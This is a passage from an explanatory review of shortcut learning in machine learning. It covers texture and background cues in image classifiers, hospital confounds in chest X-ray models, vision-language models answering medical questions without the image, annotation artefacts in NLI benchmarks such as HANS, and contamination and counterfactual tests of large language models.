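Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead. To weaken shape, they cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the pictures. The table gives each one's accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

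| | Outline broken up | Parts broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Breaking up the parts hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relied mainly on local shape. A more modern training procedure removed much of this weakness without changing the architecture.

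A network can rely on texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still classify images correctly without texture. Suppose a network recognises cats equally well by fur and by outline, but gives fur slightly more weight. It will classify by fur whenever the two disagree. Smoothing away the fur won't lower its accuracy, because the outline still gives the right answer. The conflict test would therefore make this network look wholly dependent on texture, while the removal test would suggest that texture didn't matter.

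The dispute is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", although each bottle has a shape, so Burgert and colleagues could count much of that "texture" as local shape. Both groups agree that the basic ResNet-50 depends little on an object's overall outline, since it kept 83% of its accuracy when the outline was cut into nine pieces and shuffled.

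The removal test also has a weakness, because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the test left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect the harsher treatment of shape. It is safer to compare people and networks on the same alteration, and the basic ResNet-50 does much worse than people when the parts are out of place.

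Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to both methods in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They found that many of the conflict images are hard to recognise by either shape or texture. When networks could choose from their full list of categories, they identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Shape bias doesn't show how often networks recognise either cue, because it is a ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

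Kim and colleagues made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures, and gave a network a score of $1/r$ on each picture if it ranked the right category in position $r$. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The choice of categories may affect this figure, since the team picked ten that people recognise by shape and ten that people recognise by texture. Training methods designed to encourage the use of shape, including training on restyled images, still increased the preference for shape on the new test.

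"Biased towards texture" is too strong for the basic ResNet-50, but the claim that it relies on local detail is better supported. The cues a network uses also depend on its training data. Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on satellite images.

### Animals in the wrong place

Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, offer a natural test of whether classifiers rely on backgrounds, because each camera stays in one place and its background hardly changes. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) trained networks on pictures from some of twenty cameras, then tested them on new pictures from the same cameras and from the others. The networks did very well at familiar locations and poorly at new ones, especially when they had to name the species.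 If one camera mostly photographs coyotes, a network can learn to associate that camera's background with coyotes, which doesn't help it recognize them elsewhere. But lighting, distance and viewing angle also change between locations, so the background may explain only part of the drop.

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models' accuracy on photographs of the same kind of animal against different backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. The models were much less accurate on the unusual backgrounds. The researchers had chosen pairs of backgrounds on which one CLIP model did badly, so the size of the drop doesn't show how accurate CLIP is on animals in general. The result is still informative because other CLIP models, with different designs and training data, also did badly on these pairs, while networks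 trained on ImageNet were less affected. Many earlier robustness tests targeted regularities in ImageNet, so they could miss the ones that CLIP had learned from the web.

### Recognising the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

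| Trained on | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals seemed to produce a far better classifier. But 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH, so knowing the hospital was very useful. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If $a$ is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ is the share of the others that come from NIH, and ties count as half, then

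$$\text{AUC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\big] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

In the full dataset, $a$ is 0.915 and $b$ is 0.799, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test X-rays.

A network could easily have learned to use the hospital as a clue to pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify where an X-ray came from, it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Its clues included the small markers that show the left or right side of the body. The pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients. Networks trained at one hospital scored about the same, so most of the apparent improvement from combining the data came from telling the hospitals apart.

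To test the cause, the team built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on new ones from the training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was 9% and the other's was 1%, the network's score rose on X-rays from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those results are imprecise, but the experiment links the misleading gain to the difference in rates.

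This problem was even more extreme in X-ray datasets for COVID-19. Developers needed images quickly and often took COVID-19 cases from one collection and other patients from another, so any difference between the collections also distinguished the labels. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that the resulting systems relied on these differences instead of signs of disease, and that they seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals. They also warn that a good result on outside data doesn't prove that a system relies on signs of disease, because the outside data may contain the same shortcut.

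Checking a dataset for specific shortcuts can therefore reveal more than another accuracy score. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single property, such as the sharpness or contrast of an X-ray. If one of these networks can tell COVID-19 cases from the rest, the property is a possible shortcut. Both sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

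### Answering medical questions without the image

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, so they can also rely on the text instead of the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from medical quizzes. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. Answering correctly without the image isn't necessarily a fault, because the description of the patient may be enough for a diagnosis.

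For a stricter test, they chose 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would give 20%. They then replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should have made the test easier. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9% with the images but fell to 20.0% without them. Its earlier advantage over guessing without the images seems to have depended on familiar sets of options, and it may have seen some of the questions during training, since many are public.

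*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that four leading models from 2025 kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy across six medical and general benchmarks when the images were missing. The models often described the missing images in confident detail. These percentages somewhat overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without. Guessing alone would score 20%, and after subtracting 20 points from both scores, GPT-5.1 still kept about half of its score without the images.

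Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the small model was trained on the benchmark's own questions, its result is little evidence of how the leading models reached their answers. But it shows that the wording contained enough regularities for a model to get a very high in-distribution score.

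Some of these regularities are familiar from badly written exams. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited questions in which the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, while keeping the medical content and the right answer. The models' accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average. It fell by 3.5 points when they removed giveaway words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options. Across thirteen configurations of openly available models, average accuracy was 62.6% with everything provided, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options.

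Other benchmarks are much harder to answer without the images. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a test built from CT and MRI scans, models scored close to chance without them. Wang and colleagues also assembled 1,000 questions on which models scored 5.2% without the image. That is well below chance, which suggests that the selection favoured questions the models got wrong when guessing from the text.

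A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping a yes-or-no question fixed and replacing the X-ray with another patient's. A perfect model would keep its answer if the correct answer for the new X-ray was the same, and switch if it was the opposite.

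| System | Changed when the right answer stayed the same | Changed when the right answer was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier, for comparison | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often in both cases, so they weren't following the medical finding. The other three vision-language models used the X-rays, but kept about half of their originally correct answers after those answers became wrong. Poor reading of X-rays, rather than reliance on the words, could account for much of this, since the image-only classifier received no questions and still failed to change about 40% of its answers.

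These models are open, and most are fairly small. Gu and colleagues tried a similar swap with GPT-5 on 40 questions, replacing each image with one that matched an originally wrong option. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as evidence of brittle associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder. A model that ignored the images would have kept giving the old answers, so GPT-5 must have been using the images for many of these questions.

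### Coarse patterns

Some shortcuts are hard to see because they are spread across the whole image. Any image is a sum of wave-like patterns of different widths. Broad patterns (low frequencies) carry shading and overall brightness, while narrow ones (high frequencies) carry fine detail such as the weave of a cloth.

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which fine detail should matter most, such as classifying tissue samples and textiles. They removed one frequency band at a time from the test images and found that the networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest bands. When they trained and tested new networks on images with the low frequencies removed, accuracy on data from the same source rose by up to 10%. Simulated fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, cut the original networks' accuracy by up to 70%, and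 removing those frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

Networks may rely on backgrounds partly in this way. Şirin and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of animals and objects in four kinds of setting, such as grass or water, and tested them in a different one. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% in one test and 4% in another.

In the cow example, the background rule was the most accurate one available on the training source. Here, training did not find a more accurate rule until the easier cue was gone. The data alone don't explain that, so this case is better evidence of simplicity bias than the cow example.

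Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, found a similar failure in images of prostate tissue. They photographed the same samples in infrared, which records chemical information, and in ordinary colour after staining. A ResNet-50 trained to detect tumours was right 83.9% of the time on the stained images but 76.4% on the infrared ones. Reducing each infrared image to a single average colour and retraining lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network had gained almost nothing from the shapes and arrangement of the cells in the infrared images. The same change lowered accuracy on the stained images by more than 20 points.

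The infrared images did contain the missing information, because another network could convert them into artificial stained images, and a ResNet-50 trained on those reached 83.2%. The conversion adds computation, so this doesn't prove that the original network had enough steps to find the better rule directly. But resetting whole layers to random values harmed the infrared network less than the stained-image network, which suggests that the infrared network wasn't using all the computation it had.

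## How did earlier language models pass tests without the skill tested?

Years before anyone gave GPT-5 medical quizzes without the images, researchers had found that text-only tests also contained clues to their answers. Between about 2017 and 2021, researchers usually trained or fine-tuned a separate network for each benchmark and tested it on held-out examples from the same source. The best-known network was BERT, a Transformer that Google released in 2018. Google first trained it to fill in missing words in a large body of text, which is called pretraining, and other researchers then fine-tuned it for their own tasks. BERT and its successors came close to human scores on several benchmarks, partly by using patterns that had little to do with the task.

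Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. If the first is "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, so its label is *entailment*. "The pets are sitting on a couch" can't be true of the same scene, so its label is *contradiction*. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might or might not be true, so its label is *neutral*.

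### Guessing from the second sentence alone

Telling whether one sentence follows from another should require seeing both. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, represented as a collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. They used the two main benchmarks of the time: SNLI, whose first sentences are mostly photo captions, and MultiNLI, which covers several kinds of writing.

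| Test set | Always choosing the commonest label | Second sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of writing as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of writing | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The clues came from the way people had written the examples. Online workers read a sentence and wrote three more to go with it, one for each label, and many used the same shortcuts. For a sentence that followed from the first, they reworded the first more vaguely, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "sad". For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody" or said someone was sleeping, which rules out most activities. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

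Researchers call these regularities annotation artefacts. Some may come from the instructions given to workers. SNLI's makers showed their workers the sentences about dogs in a field as an example. Those sentences contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"), all of which became common in the data.

To find the telling words, Gururangan and colleagues compared how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

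$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

The result is 0 for a word equally common under every label. If a third of all examples are contradictions, the fraction is 3 for a word that appears only in contradictions. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, so no single word accounts for the 67%. Sentence length also helped predict the label. In SNLI, half of the second sentences with at least 12 words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer words followed from the first sentence.

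Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into "easy" examples, which their classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading networks classified 93.4% of SNLI's easy examples correctly and 72.7% of its hard ones. The researchers conclude that such networks rely heavily on artefacts. But a network that used only the clues available to their classifier would have failed nearly all the hard examples, so the best network must often have used the first sentence too.

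Deleting the easy examples from the training data can create new clues. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word appears only in the other two categories and becomes a clue that the answer is not contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that having a language model write the sentences doesn't avoid such clues either.

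### Three word-overlap heuristics

The workers had another habit, which was to delete a few words from the first sentence and hand in the rest. In SNLI, 8.8% of the second sentences that followed from the first used only words from it, compared with 0.2% of the others. A network could therefore learn that shared words mean entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to find out whether networks had learned this. It targets three shortcuts, which they call heuristics:

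- **Lexical overlap:** anything made up of words from the first sentence follows from it. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** any unbroken run of words from the first sentence follows from it. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence, such as a clause, follows from it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

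Each heuristic is a special case of the one before. For each, HANS has 10,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the heuristic gives the right answer on half of them. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that a network couldn't find the answer from the relative plausibility of the two sentences. They used only verbs that appear in the necessary constructions at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data.

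After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84% on the dataset's ordinary test. It was then tested on HANS, which has only two answers, "follows" and "doesn't follow", so guessing would give 50%.

| Heuristic | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Three older networks did about as badly as BERT or worse. BERT was never right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

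HANS is harder than MultiNLI for people too. Online workers averaged 76% on it, and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), so the heuristics don't explain their mistakes. Nearly all of BERT's errors, by contrast, came from judging that the second sentence followed when it didn't.

Training did little to steer networks away from the heuristics. McCoy and colleagues found that lexical overlap gives the right answer on 2,158 of the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI and the wrong answer on 261. A network that got all 261 wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence has a negation and the second doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a network could get those right with another shortcut.

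BERT failed on HANS even though its design could handle the sentences. Earlier tests had shown that it could match verbs to their subjects, so it could probably already tell subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rounded to 100% in all six parts of HANS. It had the same number of layers as before, so it already had enough steps per answer for these sentences.

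One of the older networks discards word order, so it cannot distinguish the two sentences about the doctor and the lawyer. Even after the same extra training, it was right on only 26% of the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer.

The perfect scores don't show that BERT had learned to reason about sentence structure, since the extra pairs came from the same templates as the test. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training with some templates left out. On pairs like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" and "The senator saw the actor", BERT's accuracy rose from 1% to 93% even though that template had been left out. But when the only passive sentences in the extra data were ones that didn't imply the second sentence, BERT got 0% on passives that did, although it had been right on all of those before. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that nothing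 follows from a passive sentence.

Networks fine-tuned in this way still tend to fail HANS. The networks in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered that the second sentence follows from the first in 94.7% of HANS examples. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, did much better in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), but it still missed more than a quarter of the cases where the subsequence heuristic fails.

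### Balancing a cue word

In the argument reasoning comprehension task, a network reads a reason and a claim and picks the unstated assumption that connects them. For example, "It is raining" supports "You should take an umbrella" if it is bad to get wet, but not if it is good to get wet. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced the test. The neural networks of the time did barely better than guessing, and the paper took this as a sign that looking at the words alone could not solve the task.

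Two years later, Niven and Kao fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on it 20 times (*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, 2019). The best run scored 77%, while people without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao were suspicious of this result because the questions depend on world knowledge that 1,210 training examples could hardly supply.

They found that the word "not" gave away many answers. They call the share of questions in which only one of the two options contains a word its coverage, $\xi$, and the share of those in which that option is correct its productivity, $\pi$. If a network picks the option with the word whenever it can and guesses otherwise, its accuracy is

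$$\xi\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\xi)$$

In the training data, "not" appeared in only one of the two options in 66% of questions, and that option was correct 65% of the time. Choosing it whenever possible and guessing otherwise would score 60%. On the test questions, the figures were 77% and 52%, which would give a score of only 52%, so "not" can't explain BERT's 77% by itself. Niven and Kao found other cues in common words such as "is" and "do", and BERT seemed to combine them. It relied on "not" less than simpler networks did, apparently because it had learned when to ignore it. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the two options alone, without the reason or the claim, its best run still reached 71%.

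To balance the cues, they added a second copy of every test question with the claim negated, which makes the other option correct. In the copy, the claim becomes "You shouldn't take an umbrella", and the correct assumption is that getting wet is good. A rule that looks only at the options picks the same one both times and is right once, so it scores 50%. BERT, still trained on the original questions, averaged 50% on this test, and its best run reached 53%.

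The result on the balanced test removes any reason to read BERT's original 77% as evidence of understanding. It doesn't quite prove Niven and Kao's stronger conclusion, that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. A network that understood some of the arguments but gave more weight to the cues would also score about 50%.

### A hundred runs of the same network

BERT's results on HANS came from a single fine-tuning run. McCoy, Min and Linzen repeated the fine-tuning 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same MultiNLI data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

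| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, held-out examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, where lexical overlap fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, where subsequence fails | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, where constituent fails | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |

The swapped sentences are part of the lexical-overlap group. On MultiNLI, the runs had similar scores, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, so a developer couldn't have told from the benchmark how differently they handled a swapped subject and object. Tumour classifiers with equal scores at familiar hospitals similarly differed in their scores at a new one.

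McCoy and colleagues suggest that many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, and that small accidents decide which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that runs with better and worse results on lexical overlap lie in separate basins, which are regions of parameter settings where the loss is low.

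The lucky runs seem to have made more exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic without giving it up. They had not found the general rule, since even the best one got only 55% on cases where the heuristic fails, barely above chance, and no run got above 4% on the passive sentences in that group.

The spread also makes comparisons between papers unreliable when they are based on a few runs. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinarily trained BERT averaged 9.5% on the same lexical-overlap cases over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

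### What pretraining and a few counterexamples can do

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that larger networks with more pretraining did better on HANS. They fine-tuned several networks on MultiNLI for longer than usual and averaged five runs of each. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text.

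| Network | MultiNLI | HANS, all examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

These HANS scores include the half of the test on which the heuristics are right, so a network that always answers "follows" gets 50%. If RoBERTa-large got that entire half right, its overall score of 77.1% means it got about 54% on the other half. That is well above BERT's original results but still far below the linguists' 97%.

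Tu and colleagues tested whether pretraining had taught the networks a rule that they could apply without supporting examples from MultiNLI. They deleted the training pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first but shares the most words with it. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained networks scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than networks without pretraining. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did no harm. So pretraining helped the networks learn from rare counterexamples, but most of them still needed those examples.

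By one count, MultiNLI has 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. About 85% of these are lexical-overlap cases. RoBERTa-base also did best on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, scoring 88.5%, compared with 70.0% on the constituent part and 63.9% on the subsequence part.

The number of counterexamples a network needs depends on the task. In another test, PAWS, a network decides whether two questions with the same words in a different order mean the same thing, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The usual training data for this task contain 247 counterexamples to the rule that questions with the same words mean the same thing. Pretraining made little difference here, as RoBERTa-base reached 42.6% and BERT-base without pretraining reached 40.6%.

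To see whether PAWS was harder to learn than HANS, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on about 12,000 examples of each test. All of them soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex.

Longer training also helped. BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped when the benchmark score levelled off, as was normal, would have kept a network that relied on the shortcut more than it had to. The delay fits simplicity bias better than a shortage of evidence, since the counterexamples were in the data from the start. But the improvement disappears when the counterexamples are removed from the training data.

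### Can a second dataset reveal a shortcut?

McCoy and colleagues could design HANS to expose word-overlap heuristics because they already suspected that models used them. A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts to look for usually tests a network on a second dataset for the same task and treats a good score as a sign that it isn't using shortcuts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether this works for question answering, where a network finds the answer to a question in a passage of text.

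Researchers ranked ten networks trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset of questions about short passages, by their accuracy on each of five other datasets. They also ranked the networks by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, or choosing the first name in the passage when the question begins with "Who". To measure reliance on a shortcut, they divided SQuAD's held-out questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much lower each network's accuracy was on the second group.

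They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of networks, it checks whether both rankings put the same one first:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0. In a further test, the researchers trained a new network on each dataset and measured its average reliance on the same shortcuts. The last column of the table shows the results.

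| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking ($\tau$) | Accuracy lost without the shortcut, after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | above 0.8 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | just under 0.8 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD itself, held-out questions | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Three of the second datasets ranked the networks slightly better than SQuAD's own held-out questions did, but the other two did much worse. Natural Questions had a $\tau$ of 0.09, which means it put only slightly more than half of the pairs of networks in the same order as the shortcut ranking. The network with the highest accuracy on Natural Questions, a version of T5, lost 4.7% of its accuracy on average when a shortcut was unavailable, while the network least dependent on shortcuts lost 3.6%.

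Testing a network on a second dataset can fail to reveal a shortcut if the same shortcut works there too. Networks trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD, so those shortcuts must be useful in TriviaQA and SearchQA too. A network that uses them could then gain accuracy on the "unfamiliar" questions, much as DeGrave and colleagues warned for X-rays from outside hospitals. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because training on TriviaQA strongly encourages them and it was still one of the best datasets for detecting them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and Natural Questions also affects the scores, so accuracy there would partly measure how well a network handles the format.

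With only ten networks, a few swaps in rank can change $\tau$ noticeably, and most of the networks differed little in how much they relied on the shortcuts. The questions that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder for other reasons. The shortcut ranking covers only five shortcuts that earlier researchers had found, so a network could rank first while relying on a different one.

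## Do current language models still depend on familiar patterns?

Researchers could explain much of BERT's failure on HANS because they had its fine-tuning data and could count how often word overlap gave the wrong answer in that data. Outsiders usually can't do this for current language models, because developers rarely publish the training data, which includes a large part of the public web. Someone who writes a new test question therefore usually can't tell whether it is out-of-distribution.

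The most direct problem is contamination, where the training data contain test questions or close copies of them. People post popular benchmarks online, often with the answers, and a model that has memorised an answer scores the same as one that works it out. Wu, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) that the problem may grow with scale, because a bigger training set is more likely to include the test and a bigger model can memorise more of it.

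One remedy is to keep producing new questions. For example, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues designed a medical benchmark that researchers can regenerate (*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026). A more common remedy is to alter a known problem so that it requires the same skill but looks different. A model's accuracy should hold up if it has the skill and fall if it was relying on the familiar version. But accuracy can also fall because the alteration made the problem harder or less clear, and most disputes about these tests are over why accuracy fell.

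### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the question and $w$ is the set of conventions that people normally take for granted, such as counting in tens. They changed $w$ and kept the procedure the same.

In base 9, for example, there is no digit 9, and a column carries over when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 48, we start with 5 + 8, which is one nine and four left over. We write 4, carry 1, and add 3 + 4 + 1 to get 8. The answer is 84, while in base 10 it is 83. A model that knows how carrying works should be able to add in both bases.

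They built eleven pairs of tasks like this. In one, the model works with a made-up programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In others, it judges whether chess openings are legal after the knights and bishops have swapped places, or finds chords on a guitar with retuned strings. To check that a model had understood the new convention, the team also asked it a much simpler question, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20).

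Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all from 2023 or earlier. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but often relied on procedures that only work under the usual conventions.

People would probably do worse on the altered tasks too. An adult who has added in base 10 since childhood will make more mistakes in base 9, even after learning the method. So a drop in accuracy shows that practice matters, but not that the model has no general method. The better-than-chance scores don't prove that it has one either, because the training data may have included the altered tasks. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that their altered tasks were absent from the data.

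### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, who led the work on HANS, took a different approach with Yao and others in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They started from the fact that language models are pretrained to predict the next word. This suggested that models would do better when the right answer is a common sequence of words, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter, and that they would do better on common tasks than on rare variants of them.

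A shift cipher is a good test of the first prediction. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png". Decoding moves every letter back by the same number of places, whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a very odd one, but the 2023 models decoded likely messages more accurately than unlikely ones.

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the shift cipher, the model's accuracy was 92% for the most probable messages and 47% for the least probable. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an improbable answer.

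A simple calculation shows how this can happen in a model that does know the procedure. Suppose it decodes the letters with occasional mistakes, and weighs each possible message $m$ for a coded text $c$ by how well it fits and how common it is:

$$P(m \mid c) \propto P(c \mid m)\,P(m)$$

If the decoding favours the right message over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong one is 100 times as common, the wrong one comes out 5 times as likely. If the decoding is perfect, $P(c \mid m)$ is zero for every message except the right one, so it doesn't matter how common the messages are. The drop to 47% is therefore a sign that o1's decoding was unreliable, but it doesn't mean that o1 was only guessing likely sentences, any more than a person reading smudged handwriting is only guessing when they consider what the writer probably meant.

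Task rarity affected o1 much less than earlier models. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second letter, a much rarer task, though it wrote far more reasoning for the second. A noticeable difference in accuracy appeared only when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

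### New numbers in school maths problems

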